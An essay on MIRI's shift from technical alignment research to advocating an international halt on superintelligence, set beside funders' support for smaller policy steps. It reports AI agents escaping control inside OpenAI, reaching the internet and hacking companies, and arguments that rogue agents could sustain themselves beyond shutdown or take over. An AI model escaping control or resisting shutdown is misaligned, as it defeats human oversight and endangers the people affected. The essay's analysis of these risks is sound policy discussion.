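# MIRI's turn from technical research to public advocacy for an international halt, and who pays for it

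## What MIRI was before it turned to the public

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has focused since 2000 on AI more capable than people. From 2013 to 2020, it mainly did technical research on how to make such AI safe, and it spoke mostly to technical audiences. This research was mathematical at first and closer to engineering from 2017. Since January 2024, MIRI's first priority has been to persuade the public and governments that an international agreement should halt the development of superintelligence.

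Superintelligence means AI that substantially surpasses humans in all intellectual abilities. The agenda announced in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, by MIRI researchers Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, uses a similar definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. The problem arises because engineers train a modern system instead of writing its goals into it line by line. Training adjusts a huge collection of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can yet reliably tell from those numbers what goals the system is pursuing.

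Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. It has been a large source of funding for AI safety, and MIRI was close to it early on. Soares took over as MIRI's head in June 2015, and within two weeks he was taking questions on the movement's online forum, where he introduced MIRI as a group that studies "technical problems of long-term AI safety".

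### Two decades of research

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its aim was to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the founders assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky then looked into what it would take to make such a system friendly and decided that the assumption was completely wrong. By about 2003 the institute had turned to alignment.

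From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mostly built communities, including the rationality community, a loose network of people interested in how to reason better. It also ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013, newly renamed, it cut back its public outreach and shifted its effort to mathematics, according to the Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its turn to the public ten years later was therefore partly a return to outreach, though its earlier outreach had mainly been meant to find people who might do technical work.

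The mathematics went by the name of agent foundations. Standard theories of rational choice picture an agent as a box outside the world: observations come in, actions go out, and the agent compares what would follow from each action. A real AI is a physical part of the world it reasons about. It is smaller than that world, so it cannot hold a complete model of it, and it may have to reason about copies of itself or build a successor. MIRI (2017) sorted the resulting problems into four groups:

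- Decision theory: what "if I had acted otherwise" means for an agent that is itself part of the world it is reasoning about.
- World-models: how an agent should reason when it cannot work out every consequence of what it knows, and when the thing it is modelling includes itself.
- Subagent avoidance: how to keep processes inside a system from pursuing goals of their own.
- Robust delegation: how to hand a task to another agent, such as an AI or that AI's successor, and have grounds to trust it.

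In 2017 MIRI explained how its mathematical research was supposed to help by reasoning backwards from a good future. Humanity would need a long stable period in which to decide what it wants. To get one, somebody would first have to end the period of acute danger, in which any careless developer might cause a catastrophe. MIRI thought the most likely means was some new technology, and that the most likely way to get it soon enough was an AI with only the abilities needed for the job, aligned well enough to carry out a few science and engineering tasks safely. Only a project with trustworthy leadership, tight security and a comfortable lead over its rivals could build such a system, and its developers would have to understand how the system worked internally. MIRI's research was meant to find out which approaches to AI permit that kind of understanding. MIRI believed that no existing project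 met all the conditions, but its plan was still for a careful group to build the system first. A treaty among governments was not part of the main argument.

The same year, MIRI started a second, more practical programme and began hiring software engineers for it. Soares later described its aim as finding new foundations for AI that could be aligned, without using gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of numbers by which developers train today's systems. In its *2018 Update* (2018), MIRI explained that it would no longer share its research by default.

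Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to make it their main effort. He could not say whether the fault lay in how they had gone about it, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Pace was also a problem, because he thought the field was working to a deadline and that slow progress might be no better than none. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work. MIRI said in its *December 2020 Newsletter* that it was "scaling back" these directions and looking for new ones.

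Most of what MIRI did publish in these years came from other lines of research. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are a way of describing agency without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and environment, and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses under consideration. MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of the whole. This makes it hard for anyone else to learn from the failure. The forum post *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* includes the complaint that, for some research areas, nobody outside really knew what MIRI had tried or why it had not worked. Outsiders have to rely largely on MIRI's word that the programme was promising and that it failed.

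Three people led MIRI through this period and still do. Yudkowsky is the co-founder whose views have been most influential. Soares was a software engineer at Google before he joined, and he is the main author of most of the agent foundations agenda. He became executive director in 2015, when Luke Muehlhauser left for a research post at the charity evaluator GiveWell, as Krakovna reported in *MIRI's New Executive Director* (2015). Malo Bourgon joined in 2012, soon after a master's degree in engineering, according to MIRI's *Our Team* page. He became chief operating officer in March 2016 and for years handled much of the day-to-day management while Soares worked on research and strategy.

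MIRI's money in those years came from individual donors, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In 2017 MIRI also joined a scheme in which a few donors matched gifts to groups working on effective altruist causes.

### Death with dignity

MIRI looked for a better plan in 2021 and 2022 but didn't find one. It continued its older research on a smaller scale, debated with other researchers and wrote up its views, which had become very pessimistic. Late in 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone".

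On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". The announcement was an April Fool's joke, but most of the post was serious. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, written by a reader who had heard him make the same points on other days, summarises his argument that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a strategy that could plausibly work. According to this summary, people should maximise the log odds of survival, and the frame of mind for doing so is to try to die with dignity.

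Yudkowsky used "dignity" to mean gains in the log odds of survival, which are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of survival. On this scale, a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% counts about as much as a rise from 1% to 2%, because each roughly doubles the odds (a gain of one bit, if the logarithm is to base 2). Someone who thinks survival is almost hopeless can therefore still tell a useful project from a useless one, even if the chance of survival rounds to zero both before and after the project.

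The reply accepted the strategy but objected to the slogan, which brings to mind a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. It suggested a better model might be card players who are losing badly, who look for the few draws that could still win the game and play as if one of them will come. The objection was partly practical. In the discussion under the reply, its author mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail. The people in this argument already worked on the problem or followed it closely.

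### The TIME essay

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, and a much larger audience became curious about where AI was heading. Later that month an open letter asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky did not sign it, and explained why in a TIME essay on 29 March 2023, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*.

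He thought a six-month pause was better than nothing but far too little. He believed that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. By default, he argued, such a system would not do what people want or care about them, and nobody knows how to make it care. People also could not learn by trial and error, because a failure with a superhuman intelligence would leave no one to try again. It had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he guessed that making superintelligence safe could well take half as long, or about 30 years.

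So he asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of specialised chips, track every such chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wanted the others to be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

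Most of the outrage was about those last two points. In notes he added on 30 and 31 March, Yudkowsky denied that he had called for violence or for nuclear strikes. He wrote that every law ultimately rests on force, and that he had been open about the downsides of his proposal so that people could argue they were too great. The nuclear risk he meant was retaliation by the country whose datacentre the allies had bombed. He conceded that treaties normally bind only their signatories and that striking a non-signatory would be extraordinary, though he cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. He also wrote that he did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

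The essay reached the White House within a day. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), a reporter read out the line that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. People laughed. Jean-Pierre pointed to an existing blueprint on AI and a "comprehensive process", and thanked the reporter for the drama. Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, later described this as "some concerned questioning", which makes the exchange sound more serious than it was. He also noted that the essay was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week. That is good evidence that the essay drew attention, but weak evidence of how many readers agreed with it.

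Effective altruists were divided. In the forum thread *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter said they had shown the essay to four friends outside the movement. One friend thought it made sense to slow AI down drastically, and another wanted safeguards but found the piece overwrought. Some commenters feared that the essay would alienate people who were sympathetic to alignment but still wanted to use AI. Others were appalled that a prominent member of their community wanted states to commit to pre-emptive strikes. His defenders replied that he was only being frank about what it means to treat AI like nuclear weapons.

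I think the most useful comment came from someone who put the quarrel in numbers.

This commenter took Yudkowsky to believe that the chance of doom on the present course is above 99%, which would make even a much greater risk of nuclear war worth accepting. The commenter's own estimate was below 20%, which would make the plan "absolutely insane". The two sides could have agreed on everything about treaties and airstrikes and still disagreed about the plan because of that one probability.

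In a TED talk soon afterwards, Yudkowsky said he had spent twenty years trying to get the work started early, so that there would be less of a rush at the end. "I consider myself to have failed", he said, according to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*.

### New leaders and a Senate statement

In October 2023 MIRI announced that Bourgon had become chief executive and Soares president. MIRI had begun trying out the new roles in February, before the TIME essay, and made them official in June, so the essay's success cannot have prompted the change. The change partly formalized how the two men already divided the work. But Soares also wrote that morale had been low for years and that he had seen few hopeful paths. Wider awareness of AI had since opened up social and political possibilities, and he thought Bourgon was better placed to use them.

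Yudkowsky became chair of the board, which MIRI said reflected the influence his views already had. The three men disagreed about which technical research was promising, and the board gave each of them a budget to fund the research he chose. MIRI also hired a research manager, Lisa Thiergart, and a communications manager, Gretta Duleba, who had run large engineering teams at Google.

Bourgon soon had a chance to try the political route, when Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three other senators invited him and fifteen others to a closing session of their AI Insight Forums, on "doomsday scenarios". Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought such a scenario was.

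Bourgon (2023), in his *Written statement* of 29 November, argued the case much more calmly than Yudkowsky. He wrote that developers will probably soon be able to build systems that outperform humans at most cognitive tasks. He saw no reason to expect progress to stop at the human level, since machines that matched people at chess and other tasks soon surpassed them. With anything like the current understanding, he argued, people would lose control of such systems, because developers grow them more than they build them and cannot explain their behavior. He accepted that the systems of 2023 posed no existential threat, and he thought alignment could be solved in principle, though the research might take generations.

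His requests to Congress began with things a legislature might actually pass:

- a new office with the power to license the most advanced AI development;
- until then, compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities, with the results going to the government's new AI Safety Institute, and power for the institute to stop a project in a national security emergency;
- clearer rules on when companies are liable for the damage their systems cause;
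- a registry of advanced AI chips and more money to enforce export controls;
- research into ways of checking whether a given cluster of chips is being used for AI development.

The larger aim, which Yudkowsky had set out in March, was a US-led coalition of countries that agreed not to build smarter-than-human AI, or let anyone else build it on their territory, until there was a scientific consensus that it was safe. Bourgon wanted the most advanced chips kept in a limited number of monitored clusters, again with no exceptions for governments or militaries. For countries outside the coalition, he proposed export controls to keep them from buying advanced chips or building the capacity to make them, but did not mention airstrikes.

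## MIRI's case for persuasion over research

In January 2024, a few weeks after he spoke to the senators, Bourgon published the strategy behind his visit. He listed the three objectives MIRI had settled on during 2023, with policy first, communications second and research third. In its policy work, MIRI would try to make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better and can keep them away from malicious or careless users. In its communications, MIRI would explain its view of the danger to a broad audience, chiefly to help the policy work.

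Bourgon wrote that policy efforts like these seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work. MIRI already agrees that an international halt is unlikely, so pointing this out does not rebut its case. To do that, a critic needs a plan with better odds or a reason to think the danger is much smaller than MIRI believes.

### The argument, step by step

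Across the 2024 strategy and MIRI's later statements, the argument runs as follows:

1. Superintelligence may come soon, perhaps within a few years.
2. Developers cannot make it safe with current methods, because they do not understand the systems they train. A superintelligence built this way would, by default, kill everyone.
3. Alignment research is very unlikely to fix this before somebody builds superintelligence.
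4. Survival therefore depends on delaying superintelligence until people know how to build it safely.
5. No company or country can secure that delay alone, since a superintelligence built anywhere endangers people everywhere. Governments have to agree on it.
6. Governments will make such an agreement, and enforce it, only if officials and the public understand the danger.

The claims about timing, current methods and the prospects of alignment research are empirical, though nobody can test some of them until it is too late to use the answer. The need for delay follows from them if one also judges that the benefits of getting superintelligence early are not worth the risk. The claims about what governments must do and what persuades them to act are mostly political judgements, on which MIRI's twenty years of alignment work give it no special authority.

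MIRI's timelines have been less extreme than its reputation might suggest. In autumn 2023, it polled most of its researchers on how many years away artificial general intelligence was, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one researcher answering 52. According to its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*, MIRI would not be surprised if superintelligence arrived in two years or in five, but would be surprised if it took more than twenty.

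Some forecasters outside MIRI now expect superintelligence at the near end of that range. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median at perhaps early 2028 if nobody deliberately slows down. It relies heavily on an assessment by METR, an independent evaluator, of how far AI has automated AI research inside Anthropic.

MIRI's case is strongest if AI goes quickly from matching people to far surpassing them, and the speed of that change matters as much as its date. MIRI holds that progress does not stop at the human level. In the discussion of *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 statement of its argument, someone defending the text suggested a weaker wording, that once AI becomes competitive with professionals at a task, people usually cannot keep up for more than a handful of years. A critic replied that this wording would make the argument for an AI takeover much more complicated.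 If AI systems about as good as people at software engineering or computer security exist for several years first, vastly superhuman systems will arrive in a very different world. People might use those years to study dangerous behaviour in systems that cannot yet kill them, or to have those systems work on alignment.

Few experts would deny that developers using current methods understand little of what happens inside the systems they train, but many would dispute that extinction follows by default, and the book's reviewers have challenged that claim. Still, MIRI is no longer alone in being gravely worried. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. MIRI thinks the chance is much higher.

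### Why research would come too late

MIRI's case for responding to the difficulty of alignment with a halt depends on how long the research would take compared with how soon someone will build superintelligence. Suppose that making superintelligence safe takes thirty years of research, as Yudkowsky guessed in TIME, and that somebody will build it in five. Good results in those five years would not help much, because the research would still be decades short. If governments held superintelligence back for thirty years, the same research could be enough. MIRI can therefore believe that alignment is solvable in principle and still put its effort into delaying superintelligence.

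In 2024 MIRI judged that the field's understanding was vastly below what solving alignment requires. It thought most alignment researchers were either working on topics that had little to do with the central difficulties or using approaches that assumed those difficulties away. It also judged that the field had made little progress, and it included its own work in that assessment.

MIRI's failure is weak evidence about whether other alignment researchers will succeed. The programme it gave up in 2020 tried to avoid the standard way of training AI systems. Most alignment researchers today work on systems trained that way, so they could succeed where MIRI failed, or fail for different reasons.

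MIRI's forecast is also partly about how hard people will try to solve alignment. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, opens with Yudkowsky's 2022 remark that humanity was not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard". How hard people try depends on money, priorities and fear, all of which can change quickly. If a large public campaign frightened governments into spending heavily on alignment, it could make this part of the forecast false without producing a halt.

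### What the delay is for

A halt to AI gains something only if other useful work advances in the meantime. MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, have the unusual idea that this work should be finding ways to make humans smarter, for example by uploading, which means running a human mind on a computer. They believe that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence, and would rather leave it to those smarter humans.

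Soares also had a practical reason. Officials may find it very hard to tell when AI research has become safe enough to resume, because the evidence is technical and the experts disagree. He argued that human enhancement and whole-brain emulation are far less risky, and that it is much clearer what success looks like. Others at MIRI have varying degrees of hope for these approaches.

MIRI does not oppose superintelligence as such, and wrote in 2024 that never building it would be an enormous tragedy. But if the halt has to last until people are substantially more intelligent, it could easily last for decades, and governments would have to keep enforcing it through many changes of leadership. A longer halt therefore makes MIRI's case depend more on the political half of its argument.

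### Why MIRI came to believe in politics

Until shortly before the change of strategy, MIRI had put much more hope in a technical solution than in a treaty, because the obstacles to a treaty were so obvious. Bourgon said MIRI reversed its view because it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because its public outreach had gone better than it expected.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contributed to the first change. Some people at MIRI found them more impressive than expected and concluded that few or no further advances might be needed to build something that could destroy the world. The second change came from the reception of Yudkowsky's TIME essay and of a podcast interview he gave in February 2023, and from public warnings by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It also came from a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic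 and OpenAI, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bourgon's invitation to the Senate also contributed.

These were good grounds for thinking that people would listen, but much weaker evidence that a government would give up a technology it regards as a source of wealth and military power. A company gives up almost nothing by signing a sentence about priorities, and several of the signatories went on building the systems they had warned about.

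MIRI's partial answer was that even if officials would not yet stop large training runs, this could be a critical time to set precedents and prepare the ground, because a serious AI accident short of extinction might alarm them later. It therefore also made a smaller request, that governments build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical controls they would need to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they decided to. A government can support an off switch without agreeing that it is time to use it.

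### What became of the research

In the January strategy, Bourgon planned to continue MIRI's existing alignment research programmes and enlarge the research team. By May, MIRI said it ranked policy, communications and technical governance research above technical alignment research. Technical governance research examines how rules for AI could work in practice, including how to monitor computing power and check that the parties to an agreement are keeping it.

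One person at MIRI dissented in a footnote to the January strategy. This person accepted that a push on policy and communications could help in the short term but thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run. The dissenter wanted MIRI to do technical work that supports regulation, such as developing safety standards and ways to measure whether a system meets them. The dissenter also thought MIRI should aim its arguments at government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers inside AI laboratories, and base them on experiments where possible. The dissenter expected this to achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Almost three years later, no government has agreed to a halt, so that part of the forecast looks sound.

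MIRI took some of this advice. By the end of 2024 it was setting up several new teams, according to *MIRI's 2024 End of Year Update*, and two groups have since carried out much of the new strategy. The communications team writes for the public. MIRI still does research, but much of it now concerns how to stop AI development. The Technical Governance Team studies how governments could design, monitor and enforce a halt, and has drafted a treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose to stop dangerous advances while leaving people free to use today's safe applications. The team also had six papers accepted for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference in 2026, according to MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026).

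### Why MIRI chose to be blunt

In May 2024 MIRI published its communications strategy, written by its communications manager, Gretta Duleba. The objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down worldwide development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems.

Duleba explained that MIRI asks for so much because politicians give a little to gain a little, and she feared this bargaining would turn any bill meant to keep humanity alive into a useless compromise. Half measures do about half the good for many policies, but MIRI thinks this one is different because a law that slows most developers but lets one build superintelligence leaves everyone exposed. Officials would insist on a strong enough law only if they really understood that the alternative was death for everyone, "including their children".

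She named several audiences:

- Policymakers and their staff come first, because they can enact the rules.
- Policy advisers matter because some officials cannot judge the arguments for themselves. MIRI had most hope for advisers who think carefully about risk, especially those with a background in national security.
- The general public matters because elected officials want to please voters.
- Technical readers serve partly as a check. MIRI wanted to put its claims on trial before people able to find the mistakes.

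MIRI did not expect to win over a large majority of recognised AI experts and did not think it needed to. The lack of a majority could hurt its advocacy, because an official who cannot follow the technical argument will often ask what most experts think, and MIRI's opponents can then say that most experts do not share its conclusion.

Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic and stay within the Overton window, the range of policies people regard as reasonable to discuss, but she declined. She wrote that many groups were already taking the moderate approach, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but watered the message down in public. She added that audiences were tired of political manoeuvring and could tell when somebody was manipulating them. Most importantly, she argued, the measures MIRI wanted were so drastic that only the full message could motivate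 anyone to adopt them.

Outsiders can't easily check what people say in private, but MIRI's own materials contain a suggestive example. MIRI quotes Hinton as saying that, if he were advising governments, he would put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years at 10%. It also quotes him in April 2024 saying he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%. The two figures may not directly conflict, since only the first has a deadline. But an official who heard only the 10% figure would think Hinton was much less worried than someone who heard both.

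Duleba's claim that bluntness works better is harder to support. She offered no studies or trials. She accepted that officials might discount MIRI or stop inviting it in the short run, but she expected its reputation for straight talk to survive. She admitted that MIRI was new to this work and was probably making some mistakes. Her argument implies a sensible division of labour, since a movement with plenty of moderate groups may gain more from one frank group than from another moderate one. This works only if the frank group does not make the moderates' job harder, which some readers of the TIME essay had feared would happen.

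MIRI had a similar reason for requesting a policy that most people did not yet support. Duleba thought that just having a shutdown under discussion helped a great deal, even if the idea was not generally popular. Politicians seldom adopt a measure they have never heard anyone defend. If an accident suddenly made them want to act, a worked-out proposal would already be available.

### Rocks and waves

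The strategy divided MIRI's output into two kinds. "Rock" content, such as a book or a website, is meant to stay useful for years. "Wave" content responds to events and appears mainly in the news and on social media, where people soon forget it. Duleba pictured each kind leading people to the other. Someone hears about the danger on a talk show, looks MIRI up, reads a book, and then follows MIRI on social media, where regular reminders keep the subject in mind. Mapping this cycle let MIRI look for where it was losing people.

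MIRI decided to begin with a new website, a short book for general readers, and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would leave out. The book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Soares, came out in September 2025.

Duleba also said that MIRI would leave organising protests and grassroots campaigns to others, though some of its staff attended protests as individuals. It would not build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities either, because it thought the most worrying abilities would appear only when it was already too late. US law allows MIRI, as a 501(c)(3) tax-exempt charity, to do only a limited amount of lobbying, so it works with groups that have more freedom to press for particular bills.

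### Can mathematicians persuade?

One objection is that MIRI spent most of its history on abstract mathematics for a small technical readership, and that work doesn't train people to write for a mass audience or persuade legislators. The research staff might be giving up what they did best for something others do better.

MIRI answered this objection mainly by hiring writers. Duleba looked for people who wrote very well, used only valid arguments and shared MIRI's outlook, and found few candidates who did all three. She thought it was easier to explain the danger to a good writer than to teach someone already convinced of it to write well. One new recruit had taught high-school English for nineteen years. Hiring writers weakens the objection considerably, because the people who did the mathematics need not do most of the writing. It also leaves MIRI competing with every other organisation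 that can hire good writers, many of which have far more experience of campaigns.

A reader of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* asked how to judge MIRI's next projects. A reply on MIRI's behalf conceded that its past work offered little guidance, because MIRI planned to try things it had never tried before. The exception was the book, which was also outside its usual work. The book is reasonable evidence, but it is only one project, and a book by two people who have explained the same ideas for many years is probably the kind of persuasion that suits MIRI best.

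MIRI's case is less obviously suited to advertising. rcc (2026) complained in *rcc's Shortform* that MIRI's November 2026 campaign film never defined superintelligence or explained why it would threaten anyone. Another reader thought the film was fine because plenty of people already distrust AI companies.

MIRI also wanted to depend less on Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were limited, and perhaps to find a new spokesperson. It has partly managed this, with Soares appearing at a business summit and Bourgon on Fox News by mid-2026. But its spokespeople are mostly the three people who already led the organisation.

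### The position in 2026

MIRI has since become more willing to take part in protests. In its March 2026 newsletter, MIRI (2026) advertised a march in San Francisco at which Soares planned to speak. Another group organised the march, so MIRI had not quite reversed its earlier policy, but a speech by its president is a much more public commitment than staff attending in their own time. The marchers wanted the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to promise to pause frontier research if every other major laboratory did the same, which is a narrower demand than a worldwide shutdown. Soares and Yudkowsky had also joined other researchers to brief Senator Bernie Sanders, who released a video of the meeting.

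In June MIRI launched AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis. Timely content like this had been the weaker side of its work.

Something close to the alarming accident that Bourgon had mentioned in 2024 then happened over the summer. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents escaped control inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI did not give even a partial account until the end of July.

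MIRI's autumn statements treat this as an opportunity. "Meeting the moment" says that the global conversation on AI has begun, citing the rogue AI incidents, the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and calls by AI executives and over a thousand employees for a possible slowdown. Aaron Scher of the Technical Governance Team wrote a separate policy statement, which Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf. It begins by observing that people in policy have only recently learned of a danger MIRI has warned about for over two decades.

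Two other documents answer practical doubts about a halt. In one, MIRI collects signs that China is willing to engage on AI governance. In the other, it responds to the common suggestion that somebody could simply pull the plug on a rogue AI, arguing that agents will probably soon be able to sustain themselves outside human control. If that is right, an off switch would help only if a government used it early.

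MIRI's home page still calls for delaying superintelligence "as soon as we can, for as long as necessary". More people now agree about the urgency, including some who have disputed parts of MIRI's case. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

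This urgency is also a problem for MIRI's plan, because a treaty could come too late, as MIRI expected the results of alignment research to when it stopped relying on them. Jurkovic argued in November that most nontechnical people in AI safety are pursuing plans unlikely to pay off within six to twelve months, the period in which he thinks a pause may have to begin. He wants them to press the laboratories to slow down or pause without waiting for governments, or to lobby California. He would turn to Congress or the White House only after an incident about ten times as severe as the summer's attack on the AI company Hugging Face. On his timetable, MIRI would have about a year at most to win over the public, then the US government, then the other major powers.

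## The case for working with AI companies and for smaller policy steps

If a treaty could come too late, it makes sense to look for other ways to reduce the danger. Many people who accept that AI could cause extinction have done this for years. They fund safety research that AI companies can use, train people whom companies and governments then hire, and press for rules more modest than a halt.

### What Coefficient Giving pays for

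Coefficient Giving is effective altruism's largest funder, so its grants are the best single guide, though an imperfect one, to the movement's mainstream priorities in AI. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the effective altruist label has "a lot of baggage" and that many of his staff come from outside the movement, but he still shares its goal and pays for much of its infrastructure.

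Coefficient Giving's AI fund supports technical safety research, governance and policy work, and "capacity building", according to My Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*. Capacity building mostly means finding and training people.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a spending total for only one of the three, technical safety. Spending on it rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The 2025 figure was less than a sixth of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed to all causes that year, including global health and farm animals. Berger said that better AI had made safety experiments easier, so the field now lacked money and skilled people more than useful lines of research. One grant, of $36 million in November 2025, went to Redwood Research, which OpenAI later brought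 in to help analyse the summer's attack on Hugging Face.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which had a January 2026 deadline, invited governance projects in technical governance, policy, law, international coordination and strategic analysis. Granted AI, a grant directory, also lists the leading AI companies' internal safety policies as a topic.

The training money covers alignment, forecasting, information security and the economics of AI, among other fields, according to Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*. Berger's favourite example is MATS, a programme that prepares people for careers in AI safety. It was a side project of some students when it received its first $250,000 in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni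 work full-time in AI safety and security. Some of them make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at the biggest AI companies. (Berger's wife works for MATS, as he disclosed.)

Outsiders cannot calculate reliable percentages from this because Berger gave no totals for governance or training, and some grants are private. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* added up the public grants but acknowledged not knowing the total of the private ones.

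Berger's letter does not mention advocacy for a halt. A project on international coordination might study how a treaty could work without campaigning for one. Coefficient Giving pays for political advocacy on other subjects, and was the earliest major funder of the movement to build more housing in American cities. It also wants more public discussion of AI. In May it published *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (Rosenfeld 2026), in which one of its senior staff explains to family and friends why the current course worries him. Private grants could include some for advocacy of a halt. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, gave MIRI $10 million early in 2026.

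A smaller funder, EA Funds, has similar priorities. Its new Transformative AI Fund mainly supports technical safety and governance, with some money for training and forecasting.

### Why smaller steps might do more

Berger wrote that Coefficient Giving has no "single theory of change" for AI and supports work that seems useful across many futures. For example, a company could use a good test for dangerous capabilities to decide whether to release a model, a regulator could require the test, and governments could use it to define what a treaty forbids. By contrast, most of the value of a campaign for a halt depends on governments agreeing to one.

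Small steps also give people the expertise to carry out bigger ones. Berger told Smith that philanthropy should build technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators might later hire the experts. Several bills in the US Congress would set up a regulator, which would need such people, as would anyone enforcing a halt.

Influencing decisions inside the companies may be even easier. In an earlier exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that AI companies already have alignment teams and presumably hold meetings about how much to spend on them. An outsider with a good argument only has to change the result of such a meeting, which is much easier than passing a law. He was assuming a takeoff slow enough for this to matter, with perhaps a year of major new models every few months before any period when they arrive every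 few days. Companies could use that year to have AI work on alignment. He thought the important question was how much progress 10,000 copies of an advanced model could make on the problem in a subjective century.

The obvious weakness of this approach is that it takes time. MATS needed years to grow from five fellows to its present size. Berger admitted that people who expected fast progress had predicted recent years better than he had, and his colleague Claire Zabel is building a team to prepare for very short timelines. Yet he warned that Coefficient Giving's AI spending might not rise dramatically in 2026, because he would rather help start organisations that can spend large sums in 2027 and 2028. That is a good investment only if spending in those years comes early enough to help. MIRI's treaty would also take time, so short timelines do not clearly favour either side.

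MIRI also objects that a half measure leaves everyone exposed if one developer can still build superintelligence. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) makes the milder complaint that sophisticated people worry far too much about over-regulating AI or passing slightly wrong rules. She argues that stopping AI too much would do very little harm compared with stopping it too little, and that a badly drafted rule would usually slow things down by accident. If she is right, people who favour small steps should be bolder and less fussy about them, even if they never support a halt.

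### Plan A, Plan C and SURA

On 31 October 2026 Alexander published "Against SURA" on LessWrong, a forum of the rationality community. The post defends keeping safety-minded people and companies in the race while there is no agreement to stop it.

He divides the possible plans into two groups. Plan A is to work for a global pause in AI development. The name comes from a proposal that the team behind the forecast AI 2027 published in July. Mowshowitz calls the proposal their positive vision in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The team includes Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, so at least one large beneficiary of Coefficient Giving has a leader who worked on a plan for a pause.

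Plan C is Alexander's name for everything else, but he has a particular sequence in mind. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises it like this:

1. The companies that take alignment seriously race ahead and widen their lead over the others as much as they can.
2. When AI is about to become superintelligent in a really dangerous way, they agree on a pause among themselves. (There may be only one such company by then.)
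3. They put their full effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before the less careful companies catch up.

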